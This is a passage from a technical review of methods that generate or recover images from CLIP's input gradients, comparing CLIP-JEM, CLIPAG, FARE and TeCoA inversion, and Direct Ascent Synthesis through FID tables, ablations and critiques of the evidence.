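5. Adjust the image encoder to reduce L_adv + 0.1 L_energy.

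The radius of 3.0 is twice CLIPAG's. The paper doesn't state which norm it uses, but it must be L2, because an L-infinity radius of 3.0 would let an attack replace the image altogether.

For caption tₖ with real image xₖ, the energy loss amounts to

L_energy = −log [ exp(s(xₖ, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(s(xⱼ, tₖ)/τ) + exp(s(x̃ⱼ, tₖ)/τ) ) ]

where the xⱼ are the real images in the batch, the x̃ⱼ are the drawn ones, and τ is the temperature in CLIP's usual loss. Suppose that τ is 0.01 and that a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with its caption. If the drawing for that caption reaches 0.45, the loss is about 15. If training brings the drawing down to 0.20, the loss is close to zero. The gradient that raised the drawing's score then no longer leads to the same kind of picture, and the next drawing has to raise the score in some other way.

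Earlier joint energy models saved time by storing thousands of generated images and improving them a little at each training step. This works with ten classes, but captions rarely repeat. Ganz and Elad instead generate each image from scratch and replace Langevin dynamics with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step size and usually needs far fewer steps.

They fine-tuned four CLIP models this way for 20,000 steps on eight A40 GPUs, with the text encoder frozen. The largest took ten days.

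The adversarial loss raises the scores of good images that small changes have pushed down, while the energy loss lowers the scores of bad images that gradient ascent has pushed up. Ordinary CLIP already separates noise from pictures poorly. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, white noise has a cosine similarity of about 0.25 with prompts such as "an image of a cat", while matching photographs typically reach only about 0.3.

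Another reason to expect the energy loss to help is that adversarial training controls the encoder's response only close to photographs, while a search that starts from noise begins far from them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the squared difference between a uniformly random value and any fixed one averages at least 1/12. Over 150,528 values, this puts a noise image at an L2 distance of at least about 112 from any photograph, or 37 times the training radius. The search therefore spends most of its time in a region that adversarial training never reached. The energy loss uses the final images from such searches.

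### CLIPAG's gradients without augmentation

To measure the effect of the energy loss, Ganz and Elad trained a new CLIPAG model without it, using the same ConvNext-Large encoder and settings as CLIP-JEM. CLIP-JEM generated its images in 50 steps from random noise, without augmentation. The table gives results for 30,000 MS-COCO images. Text match is the cosine similarity between image and text, computed with a ViT-B/32 model and multiplied by 100.

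| Model | Encoder | Encoder parameters | Augmentation | FID | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | ConvNext-Large | 200 million | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG | ConvNext-Large | 200 million | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM | ViT-B/32 | 88 million | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNext-Base | 88 million | No | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNext-Large | 200 million | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
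| CLIP-JEM | ConvNext-XXL | 846 million | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |

Without augmentation, CLIPAG has an FID of 82.0, which is worse than the 74.1 of StackGAN, a generator from 2016. Augmentation improved CLIPAG's FID by 34.4 points, and Ganz and Elad conclude that the quality of the gradients themselves is unsatisfying.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because the FID doesn't measure whether each image fits its caption. CLIPAG's unaugmented images still had a text match of 30.3, and in a separate test, Ganz and Elad found meaningful content in images made with the adversarial loss alone. CLIPAG's raw gradients therefore seem to carry a good deal of information about what to draw, but much less about how to make it look real.

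A cartoonish style or a second stove survives cropping and shifting, so augmentation can't remove it. This may be why CLIPAG's FID was still 47.6 with augmentation. The energy loss can penalize both flaws because it compares each generated image with real web images. It also makes the score tend to be higher for photographs, a tendency CLIPAG's score lacks.

The new CLIPAG model may not be the best possible one. The original, with a smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, scored 42.3 with augmentation, better than the new model's 47.6 (lower is better). It had an effective batch size of 40,960, compared with 128 for the new model, and the original procedure took 1,000 steps from a chosen starting image. The comparison with CLIP-JEM is still convincing because both models had the same limits on data and computation, and CLIP-JEM beat even the augmented CLIPAG by 20.9 points.

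CLIPAG with augmentation has the better text match, 33.4 compared with 31.7. Ganz and Elad attribute this to unrealistic images that align closely with the text. A clearer example in their table is the CLIP-JEM model with the highest text match, 34.5, which also has by far the worst FID of the four. It is a ViT-B/32 that started from OpenAI's weights. The model that scores text match is also a ViT-B/32, so it probably shares many of the same weaknesses.

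The ConvNext-XXL version scores about the same as a trained latent diffusion model without guidance (23.3), but guidance improves the diffusion model's score to 12.6. Ganz and Elad emphasize that CLIP-JEM is smaller than many competing models, but its parameter counts exclude the text encoder.

CLIP-JEM's gradients also work in two other programs, CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP. Ganz and Elad judged that CLIP-JEM without augmentation produced results in both comparable to those of ordinary CLIP with augmentation. CLIPAG had fallen well short of this in CLIPDraw, but the evidence for CLIP-JEM consists only of examples.

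They also used the gradients to turn a diffusion model without text input into one that follows prompts. At each of 25 denoising steps, the diffusion model estimates the finished image x̂, and CLIP-JEM corrects the estimate:

x̂ ← x̂ + c ∇ s(x̂, t)

where the constant c sets the strength of the correction. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic, so this is an easier task than starting from noise with CLIP-JEM alone.

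### Each loss on its own

Ganz and Elad also briefly trained three models, one with the energy loss, one with the adversarial loss, and one with both, then used each to generate images for 16 MS-COCO prompts. The model trained with only the energy loss produced nothing meaningful. The one trained with only the adversarial loss produced meaningful but unrealistic content, and the one trained with both was clearly the best. The paper gives the training length as 1,000 steps in one place and 500 in another. Either is a small fraction of the full 20,000, so the test doesn't rule out that the energy loss alone would work with longer training.

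The failure likely occurs because ordinary CLIP's gradients lead to noise-like patterns. A model that learns to reject one such pattern can still give a high score to countless others, so it may learn very little about real pictures.

*Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from classifiers. Its method, DAT, also trains on both attacked images and images the model generates itself, but it uses class labels instead of captions. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports an FID of 38.4 for the original joint energy model, 28.4 for adversarial training alone and 9.1 for DAT. However, SADA-JEM, a later joint energy model without adversarial training of the classifier, reached 9.4, so an energy loss can work on small images without that training.

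Yin and colleagues also found that the gradients grew out of control when they combined energy training with ordinary classification training, but stayed bounded when they used adversarial training instead. This suggests that the adversarial loss in CLIP-JEM, besides adding useful gradients of its own, may keep the energy training stable enough to succeed.

### Encoder type and size

The ViT-B/32 and ConvNext-Base encoders have the same number of parameters, but the ConvNext model's FID is 33.5 points better. Ganz and Elad hypothesize that convolutional networks have a better built-in prior for images. A convolution applies the same small filter everywhere and so treats neighboring pixels alike, while a vision transformer works on separate patches. Ganz and Elad saw a grid of patch-shaped artifacts in the vision transformer's images.

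The two encoders also differ in their starting weights and training batch sizes. The ViT-B/32 model started from OpenAI's weights, and the ConvNext models started from OpenCLIP weights trained on LAION-2B. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially since the patches are an obvious source of the grid.

With this encoder, the energy loss was not enough to replace augmentation. Without augmentation, CLIP-JEM scored 68.3, much worse than the 42.3 that the original CLIPAG reached with augmentation and the same type of encoder. Augmentation can probably cancel patch artifacts that the energy loss left in place. CLIP-JEM with a vision transformer and augmentation would be worth testing.

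Vision transformers can work as energy-based models. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) trains one that generates ImageNet pictures from pure noise with an FID of 3.82. The model takes a class label instead of text. It also works on a compressed version of the image with 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608 pixel values, and a separately trained decoder turns the result into a picture. The transformer therefore doesn't have to produce fine detail at the edges of pixel patches, but the synthesis is no longer generator-free.

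Larger ConvNext encoders generated better images, though with diminishing returns. Going from 88 to 200 million parameters improved the FID by 8.1 points, and going to 846 million improved it by another 3.3. The largest model's gain may be understated, because it trained with a quarter of the batch size and a tenth of the learning rate of the others. Generating one image took 2.4 seconds with ConvNext-Large and 4.5 seconds with ConvNext-XXL.

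A larger encoder doesn't help by itself. Yin and colleagues compared three ImageNet classifiers before and after adding images that the model draws itself to the training. Attacks have an L2 radius of 3.0, and WRN-50-4 is a wider version of ResNet-50:

| Classifier | Drawing steps in training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
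| ResNet-50 | 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |
| WRN-50-4 | None | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| WRN-50-4 | 30 | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| WRN-50-4 | 65 | 58.78% | 40.74% | 4.94 |
| ConvNext-Large | None | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| ConvNext-Large | 110 | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

With adversarial training alone, the smallest and least accurate classifier made the best pictures. The searches start from real photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes, and the paper lists zero steps for ConvNext. Its score of 44.46 therefore appears to be that of the untouched starting photographs, which would mean that following the gradient brought no improvement. After energy training, ConvNext made the best pictures of the three. Similarly, the larger ConvNext encoder in the new CLIPAG model brought no improvement over the original until Ganz and Elad added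 the energy loss.

These FIDs are also hard to compare with CLIP-JEM's because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the ImageNet models of Yin and colleagues never start from noise. They start from photographs, which already have realistic lighting, textures and layout, whereas CLIP-JEM has to create all of these.

### The missing accuracy figure

The CLIP-JEM paper reports no zero-shot classification accuracy, on clean images or under attack. This omission matters more than it did for CLIPAG, because Ganz and Elad present CLIP-JEM as a joint model with a discriminative objective, and classification is the standard test of one. CLIP-JEM may also lose more accuracy than CLIPAG, because it trains at twice the radius and its energy loss changes the scores for a reason other than text match.

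The classifiers of Yin and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the energy loss might reduce accuracy. Adding it lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 12.5 points, beyond any drop from adversarial training. For ResNet-50 and WRN-50-4, more drawing steps during training gave better pictures but lower accuracy. CLIP-JEM uses 50 steps, but nobody has tested how that number affects CLIP.

The ConvNext classifier lost only 2.5 points and became much more robust, but part of the gain in robustness comes from a change in the type of attack, because its original training used L-infinity attacks and the test uses L2 attacks. All these models are trained with ImageNet labels and tested on ImageNet, which protects their accuracy there. TeCoA likewise kept its accuracy on ImageNet but lost 13 to 19 points on other datasets, so CLIP-JEM's loss of zero-shot accuracy could be larger on other datasets than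 on ImageNet.

Researchers are still working on combining the two kinds of training, mostly in models that don't take text. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and Hao (2026) align the energies of clean, attacked and generated images, and report state-of-the-art robustness with accuracy close to the original on CIFAR and parts of ImageNet. Measuring generation, zero-shot accuracy and robustness together in a model that takes free text would answer the question that CLIP-JEM leaves open.

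### Prompts with several objects

An image can look realistic but still not match its prompt, for example if the colors of a red car and a blue house are swapped. T2I-CompBench tests for such errors with automatic judges. Ganz and Elad generated ten images per prompt and compared CLIP-JEM with published scores for versions of Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. Attend-and-Excite helps Stable Diffusion 2 include everything in the prompt.

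| Model | Color | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations | Other relations | Complex prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 | 0.134 | 0.313 | 0.339 | 0.368 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.640 | 0.452 | 0.596 | 0.146 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.414 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.557 | 0.026 | 0.334 | 0.290 | 0.376 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext-XXL | 0.567 | 0.502 | 0.613 | 0.084 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.400 |

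CLIP-JEM is better than Stable Diffusion 2 at matching colors, shapes and textures to the right objects, and Attend-and-Excite is the only listed method with a higher average. A CLIP model scores the category of other relations, such as "speak to" and "look at", which could favor CLIP-JEM. But leaving that category out doesn't reduce CLIP-JEM's lead over Stable Diffusion 2, with averages of 0.416 for CLIP-JEM's ConvNext-XXL and 0.379 for Stable Diffusion 2.

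The benchmark evidently measures something quite different from realism, since the ViT-B/32 version also beats Stable Diffusion 2 on average even though its MS-COCO images have an FID of 68.3. The good scores are evidence that CLIP-JEM's gradients contain detailed information about the text, but its pictures are not as good as Stable Diffusion's.

CLIP-JEM's weak point is spatial relations, where even the largest model scored only 0.084, well below Stable Diffusion 2's 0.134. Ganz and Elad attribute this to CLIP's known weakness with spatial language, which is hard to fix while the text encoder is frozen. If "a cat to the left of a dog" and "a dog to the left of a cat" have nearly the same embedding, they produce nearly the same gradient, however well the image encoder has been trained.

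### Scoring attacked and noisy images

If a robust score is harder to raise without improving the picture, it should also be a better judge of other systems' images. Ganz and Elad tested the ViT-B/32 version on a benchmark for text-based editing. They compared edited photographs from Imagic, the same photographs without any edit, and pure noise. An attack of 2/255 then lowered the scores of the Imagic pictures and raised the others. The table shows the average cosine with the text that describes the edit:

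| Images | Ordinary CLIP | Ordinary CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic edits | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited photographs | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

The attack reverses ordinary CLIP's ranking, so that noise scores well above the edited photographs. CLIP-JEM's ranking stays the same, and its scores change by less than 0.01. CLIP-JEM should at least withstand this attack, because 2/255 stays within the L2 radius it trained with. The attack also shrinks the gap between edited and unedited photographs from 0.021 to 0.009. With such a small gap between the averages, the order could still reverse for individual pictures.

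CLIP-JEM gives noise less than half the score it gives an edited photograph, while ordinary CLIP gives noise two-thirds. In another test, Ganz and Elad blended Imagic pictures with increasing amounts of noise. Ordinary CLIP gave noisier versions higher scores up to a blending weight of 0.45, while CLIP-JEM's scores fell. This improvement comes directly from the energy loss, which trains the encoder to give unrealistic images low scores. Neither test compares the scores with human ratings, so the tests show that CLIP-JEM is less likely to give noise a high score, but not that it agrees better with people about ordinary pictures.

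### Why the samples look alike

CLIP-JEM tends to generate similar images for the same prompt. Ganz and Elad list this as one of its two main limitations, along with its handling of spatial relations. The MS-COCO test hardly detects the problem because it pools images for many different captions.

The cause lies in how CLIP-JEM draws. Langevin dynamics adds fresh noise to the image at every step, which lets it visit many different low-energy images. CLIP-JEM only adds noise to the copy of the image on which it computes the gradient. For small noise βn, the gradient becomes approximately

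∇ₓE(x + βn, t) ≈ ∇ₓE(x, t) + βHn

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. The noise reaches the image only after multiplication by H, so it has almost no effect in directions in which the gradient barely changes. Ganz and Elad also kept β small for stability. Most of the variation therefore comes from the random starting image, and the search climbs toward a few high-scoring pictures instead of sampling from the whole range of suitable ones.

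More noise might increase variety but would probably reduce quality. Lee and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in their energy-based model. Extending the search from 40 to 60 steps improved both the FID and the Inception Score. Beyond 60 steps, the Inception Score kept rising while the FID got worse, because the pictures became sharper and more typical of their class but less varied.

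## Images recovered from FARE-trained encoders

FARE trains an image encoder only to keep its embeddings from changing much under attack, using ImageNet photographs without labels or captions. If a FARE encoder's gradients lead to recognizable pictures, robust training can have this effect without being designed for it. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by searching for images that match a given embedding. The search produced noise with ordinary CLIP, but with robust encoders it recovered the main content of photographs from their embeddings and produced recognizable but less realistic pictures from short texts.

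The CLIP encoders in these experiments are all ConvNeXt-Base networks pre-trained on LAION-2B. One is the ordinary model, and the others are copies fine-tuned with FARE and TeCoA for two epochs on ImageNet at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. The team also applied FARE to DINO, a vision transformer that has no text encoder. They trained robust versions of CLIP's vision transformers too, but show no images recovered from them.

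The study's main purpose was to measure image similarity. On one test, FARE raised the CLIP encoder's agreement with human similarity judgments from 87.2% to 90.6%.

Unlike CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM, these encoders have published zero-shot accuracy figures. On clean images from 13 datasets, the ordinary CLIP model averaged 71.6%, the FARE version 60.2% and the TeCoA version 56.2%.

### Inversion as an optimization problem

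Feature inversion starts from the embedding of a photograph x and looks for an image x̂ whose embedding points in the same direction. Text inversion does the same with the embedding of a text t:

feature inversion: maximize cos( f(x̂), f(x) ) over images x̂

text inversion: maximize cos( f(x̂), g(t) ) over images x̂

The quantity in text inversion is CLIP's usual match score. In practice, Croce and colleagues minimize the squared distance between the two embeddings after scaling them to length one. This distance equals 2 − 2 cos, so the two problems have the same solutions. Each search works as follows:

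1. Start from a gray image with every pixel value at 0.5, and add random noise of at most 8/255 to each value.
2. Follow the input gradient with APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack. The initial step size is 200, and APGD reduces it when progress stalls.
3. After each step, pull the image back to within an L2 distance of 100 from the start and clip the pixel values to their permitted range.
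4. Stop after 500 steps.

This is an ordinary L2 attack with a radius of 100. An L-infinity perturbation of 4/255 has an L2 size of at most 6.1, so the radius is about 16 times the size of the largest perturbation in training. Spread evenly, a distance of 100 would change each pixel value by about 0.26. That is enough to form a complete picture, but not one with extreme contrast, since an image with only pure black and white pixels would be 194 away from gray.

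The procedure uses no generator or augmentation, and it starts from a gray image that contains no hint of the target. Apart from the initial noise and the clipping, the final image is this gray image plus a weighted sum of the input gradients from each step, so anything recognizable in it must come from the gradients. Croce and colleagues do not show individual gradients, though, and some of them could be hard to interpret even when their sum is clear.

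### Photographs recovered from their embeddings

The original photograph is a perfect solution to feature inversion, but the search uses only its embedding. The embedding has 640 numbers, while the photograph has 150,528 pixel values, so a great many images could have nearly the same embedding.

With ordinary CLIP, the search produced images that look like noise. Croce and colleagues found that searches with the FARE and TeCoA encoders recovered the subjects, colors and layout of the originals quite accurately, including small details such as writing. They judged the TeCoA images slightly sharper than the FARE images. The robust DINO encoder also recovered features of the originals, but often with a pattern of square patches like that Ganz and Elad saw with CLIP-JEM's vision transformer.

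Croce and colleagues also repeated the search from two random starts for each of four photographs, using the FARE encoder. The recovered images differed mainly in small shifts, and some were mirror images of the original. They conclude that the encoder captures what a picture is about and ignores other aspects, as people do. The mirroring occurs because captions rarely mention which way a subject faces, so CLIP's training does little to make the encoder distinguish a picture from its mirror image. The search starts from flat gray with small random noise, and because flat gray is its own mirror image, the noise determines which version appears. Eight runs are too few to show what else about an image the embedding doesn't determine.

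For a numerical test, the team recovered 100 MS-COCO photographs with each of five encoders. Every encoder then judged how similar the recovered images were to the originals. The table gives the average cosine similarity, with the encoder that guided the search on the left and the judges across the top:

| Guide | CLIP | CLIP, FARE | CLIP, TeCoA | DINO | DINO, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
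| CLIP, FARE | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| CLIP, TeCoA | 0.64 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| DINO, FARE | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The noise images recovered from ordinary CLIP have embeddings with a similarity of 0.99 to those of the photographs. The search therefore succeeded in matching the embeddings, and more steps would not have helped.

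Ordinary DINO is the most useful model for scoring images from the CLIP encoders because it was trained separately from them. Measured with DINO, images from ordinary CLIP have a similarity of 0.07, compared with 0.43 for FARE and 0.49 for TeCoA. The pattern holds for all five scoring models. When each model's score for its own images is excluded, images from every robust model score higher than images from every ordinary one.

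Croce and colleagues say that the robust encoders consistently give low scores to images from ordinary encoders, but the TeCoA encoder gives them scores of 0.64 and 0.66. It may give fairly high similarities to any two images, and the average similarity between unrelated photographs would show whether it does. Without that baseline, one can compare the numbers only within a column. The test also had no human judges.

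Both DINO judges rate the TeCoA images higher than the FARE images, which fits the impression that the TeCoA images are sharper. FARE preserves CLIP's original embeddings much better, but feature inversion doesn't require them, because the same fine-tuned encoder is used to compute both the target and the match. Preserving them should matter more in text inversion, where the target comes from the unchanged text encoder.

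### Paintings, a person and an octopus

Croce and colleagues show text inversion for six prompts:

- "The Last Supper by Leonardo da Vinci"
- "The Scream by Edvard Munch"
- "Yoshua Bengio", the name of a well-known computer scientist
- "An astronaut riding a horse"
- "An octopus playing chess"
- "A dragon playing the piano"

Ordinary CLIP again produced noise. Both robust encoders produced pictures with clearly recognizable features of what the text named. These pictures are the only evidence for text inversion, as the paper gives no FID, similarity score or human rating for them. The paper therefore can't show whether FARE does better than TeCoA, as their losses would suggest, on texts far from the ImageNet class names.

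FARE fine-tuning used no captions, and none of the six prompted subjects is an ImageNet class. CLIP must therefore have learned what *The Scream* looks like during pre-training, even though following ordinary CLIP's gradients produces only noise. Robust training seems to have made this information accessible through the gradient rather than added it.

Croce and colleagues describe the paintings and the person as memorized. This is reasonable for a famous painting, because nearly every picture captioned "The Scream" shows the same composition, but it doesn't show that CLIP has stored any particular photograph. An octopus playing chess is probably rare in the training data, so the picture of one more likely combines things CLIP learned separately.

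The evidence about people is weaker because it comes from one name, and a viewer who has read the name may see a likeness that isn't there. A better test would invert the names of many people, some famous and some not, and ask viewers who haven't seen the names to match each recovered image to one of several photographs. It would also show how often a name has to appear in the training data before a face can be recovered, which matters for privacy.

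### Why text inversion looks less realistic

Images recovered from photographs look more realistic than those made from texts. Croce and colleagues suggest that the main reason is the modality gap, meaning that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the embedding space even when an image and a text match.

The gradient formula shows how this could cause trouble. The target affects the gradient only through the term t̂ − s û, the part of the target's direction that is missing from the image's embedding. With s as the current cosine, the length of this term is

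‖t̂ − s û‖ = √(1 − s²)

In feature inversion, s is 1 at the original photograph, so this term is zero and the search can stop there. In text inversion, a good photograph of the subject might have a cosine of only 0.3 with the text, which leaves the term with a length of 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. The search will usually continue past the photograph toward embeddings that no natural image has, and the picture may get worse as its score rises.

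Text inversion may also look less realistic because a text specifies less than a photograph. A photograph's embedding contains information about one particular scene, including its colors and layout, while a text such as "An octopus playing chess" leaves almost all of this open. This difference could make text inversion look less realistic even if text and image embeddings occupied the same region. The displayed examples also favor feature inversion, because its targets are real images, while half of the text prompts describe imaginary scenes.

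One could separate these explanations by taking captioned photographs from MS-COCO and inverting four kinds of embedding with the same FARE encoder. The first two are the embeddings of each photograph and its caption. The third is the caption's embedding shifted into the image region, for instance by adding the average difference between image and text embeddings. The fourth is the average embedding of several photographs that fit the caption, which lies closer to the image region than the caption's embedding but contains less detail about any one scene than a single photograph's. If the shifted caption embedding gave pictures as realistic as the photograph's embedding does, the gap would be the main cause. If the averaged embedding gave pictures as poor as the original caption embedding does, missing detail would be the better explanation.

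D'Orazio and colleagues already use a similar shift with ordinary CLIP. For each prompt, they find the most similar captions in a collection of captioned images and compute the rotation R that best maps those captions' embeddings onto the embeddings of their images:

minimize ‖R E_T − E_I‖ over all rotations and reflections R

E_T contains the text embeddings and E_I the matching image embeddings. The search targets the rotated prompt embedding R g(t). D'Orazio and colleagues say the rotation improves the images, but their test doesn't isolate its effect. On 1,000 MS-COCO captions, their full method had an FID of 107.1. The FID was 185.1 without a schedule that makes the search settle coarse features before fine ones, and 111.3 with neither the schedule nor the rotation.

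Taken literally, the last two figures mean that the rotation made the images much worse without the schedule. But the paper's discussion treats the last variant as if it lacked only the rotation. In that case, the rotation improved the FID by 4.2 points, a small difference for 1,000 images. Under either reading, the results don't give much support to the modality gap as the main cause. The same rotation would be easy to test with a FARE encoder, whose gradients are less noisy.

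### Adding augmentation

Croce and colleagues also ran the six prompts with settings based on CLIPAG's. At each step, they averaged over 32 views of the image, randomly altered with DiffAugment. They used the Adam optimizer for 1,000 steps with an initial step size of 0.1.

With these settings, even ordinary CLIP produced interpretable pictures. Those from the FARE and TeCoA encoders were still clearly better, mainly because they had much less fine-grained noise. The CLIPAG paper never ran ordinary CLIP through its full pixel procedure, and this comparison comes close to supplying that control. It suggests that part of CLIPAG's success came from augmentation, and that robust training improves the pictures further.

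The encoders can be compared fairly because they all used the same settings. The improvement over the plain searches is harder to interpret, since the optimizer and the number of steps changed along with the augmentation. The encoder also processed 32,000 views per picture instead of 500 single images. As with the plain text inversions, the evidence consists of displayed examples.

Croce and colleagues prefer the plain search for studying an encoder. An encoder normally compares a single image with a text, so a picture that matches the text only on average over 32 altered views doesn't show which images the encoder scores as a match. This objection doesn't matter if the goal is to make attractive pictures.

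No published work yet seems to use FARE or TeCoA encoders to make input-gradient maps, or counterfactual images, which change a photograph just enough to alter its classification. Both would be natural next steps because they start from photographs, where these encoders have been trained to be robust. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Rocamora et al., 2025) reports that adversarially fine-tuning CLIP's text encoder made it easier to reconstruct a text from its embedding by direct optimization. Robust training may therefore make both of CLIP's encoders easier to invert.

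## Images from ordinary CLIP, without adversarial training

Ordinary CLIP can also turn text into a recognizable picture without a generator or any change to its weights. Croce and colleagues got such pictures by averaging over altered copies of the image, and three other teams have done so by restricting the search in other ways. On MS-COCO captions, the best of these methods has an FID of 72.5 (lower is better), which is close to the 68.3 of CLIP-JEM's ViT-B/32 version but much worse than the 42.3 of CLIPAG with augmentation.

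CLIP's weights stay the same, so its gradients are as noisy as before. The pictures show that a well-designed search can use noisy gradients, but they don't show that a person could recognize anything in the gradients themselves.

### Penalties and a growing image

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels to maximize

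the average of cos( f(A(x)), g(t) ) − α TV(x) − β ‖x‖₁

A is a random alteration that rotates, shifts, resizes and recolors the image, and half the time also adds noise. TV is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels, so its term penalizes static. The last term penalizes large pixel values.

The image also grows during the search, from 64 by 64 pixels to 128 by 128 after 900 steps and 224 by 224 after 1,800. The search ends after 3,400 steps. At its smallest size, the image has only about 8% as many values as at the end, so the search has to settle the layout before it can add fine detail.

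Most of Kazemi and colleagues' examples use a ViT-B/16 model. One shows a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals. The researchers found the faces of well-known actors completely recognizable, but relations between objects were less reliable. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, which they attribute to CLIP treating a prompt as a set of separate words.

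The alterations and penalties are the same for every prompt, so the content of these pictures must come from CLIP. The pictures also vary with the CLIP model. For one actress's name, an automatic checker flagged 94 of 100 images as sexually explicit with OpenAI's model, but 43 with a model of the same size trained on LAION-2B. CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million captioned images produced much worse pictures than OpenAI's, which was trained on 400 million. Kazemi and colleagues suspect the amount of data explains this, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

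The original paper reports no scores for image quality. D'Orazio and colleagues later measured an FID of 140.1 and an Inception Score of 4.8 (higher is better) for this method, so the displayed examples are probably much better than its typical output for MS-COCO captions. The method also produced the extreme CLIP similarity of 61.4.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort, who had attacked CLIP within a week of its release, later turned the same kind of attack into a way of making pictures. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, work at all sizes at once instead of letting the image grow. They build the picture from components that range from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels:

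z = Σᵣ Uᵣ Pᵣ

Pᵣ is a component of r by r pixels, and Uᵣ enlarges it to full size. The 1 by 1 component sets the overall color, the small components set broad areas of light and dark, and the largest can change single pixels. The search adjusts all the components together.

The method later served another purpose in the work of Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. In their version, the picture is

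x = ½ + ½ tanh(z)

The function tanh keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, and the search starts from flat gray.

Fort and Whitaker use 100 steps. At each step, they make 32 copies of the picture, shift each one at random and add noise, then adjust the components to raise the match score. They use three CLIP models together. Wybitul and colleagues follow the original settings for the alterations, with shifts of up to 56 pixels and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

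The sum of components does not rule out any picture, because the largest component could produce any pattern of noise by itself. What changes is how quickly different patterns grow. By the chain rule, the gradient for component Pᵣ is Uᵣᵀ∇s, where ∇s is the gradient with respect to z. A step of size α on every component therefore changes z by

α Σᵣ Uᵣ Uᵣᵀ ∇s

A row of four pixels shows the effect. Suppose there are three components, with one, two and four values, and that enlarging a component simply copies its values. The table shows how far each component moves a pixel, in units of α:

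| Gradient over the four pixels | One value | Two values | Four values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient has the same length in all three rows, but the uniform pattern grows seven times as fast as the alternating one. An optimizer that moves every value equally far, however small its gradient, would give totals of 3, 2 and 1. In both cases, broad shapes appear before fine noise builds up. A much longer search could presumably still fill the picture with noise, so stopping after 100 steps may be part of why the method works.

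The shifted copies also suppress fine patterns because moving the alternating pattern by one pixel inverts it, so its contributions from different copies tend to cancel. If the gradient noise were independent across copies, averaging over 32 copies would make it about 5.7 times smaller (√32) relative to the part that all the copies share. Using several CLIP models helps for a similar reason, since a pattern that raises one model's score may not raise the others'.

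### The evidence for Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained to tell images apart "inherently contain powerful generative capabilities". Their evidence is mostly examples, including style transfer and pictures made from text. They report no FID, Inception Score or CLIPScore. Their ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, also consists of pictures, so it can show that a part matters for the displayed prompts, but not how much it matters on average.

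They do report that the pictures have the same kind of frequency spectrum as photographs, in which power falls roughly as the inverse square of the spatial frequency. This is good evidence that the method avoids fine noise, but weak evidence that the pictures show anything, because one can scramble a photograph into meaningless clouds without changing its spectrum.

Fort and Whitaker also admit that some CLIP models work badly with the method for no obvious reason. This weakens the claim that such models can inherently generate images, and it means that a demonstration with three chosen models may not be typical.

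Measurements by D'Orazio and colleagues suggest that using several models helps a great deal. On MS-COCO, Direct Ascent Synthesis had an FID of 161.8 with one model and 121.6 with three.

Another weakness appeared when Wybitul and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images. They looked for pictures that match the model's internal representation of a word such as "Jupiter". For the first layer, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals when told that the picture showed an animal, but many of the pictures it recognized would not be easy for people to recognize.

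This result comes from Gemma 3, not CLIP, and matching an internal representation may be harder than matching a CLIP embedding. Still, it shows that an independent model can recognize what a picture from this kind of search is meant to show even when the picture is unclear to a person. Wybitul and colleagues describe Direct Ascent Synthesis as essentially an adversarial attack. The restrictions make a real picture more likely but don't guarantee one.

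### A small network that stores the picture

D'Orazio and colleagues first posted their method in May 2025, three months after Direct Ascent Synthesis appeared. Their method also leaves CLIP unchanged, but it stores the image in a small neural network called an implicit neural representation. This network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color, so running it for every pixel produces the whole image, and changing its weights changes the image.

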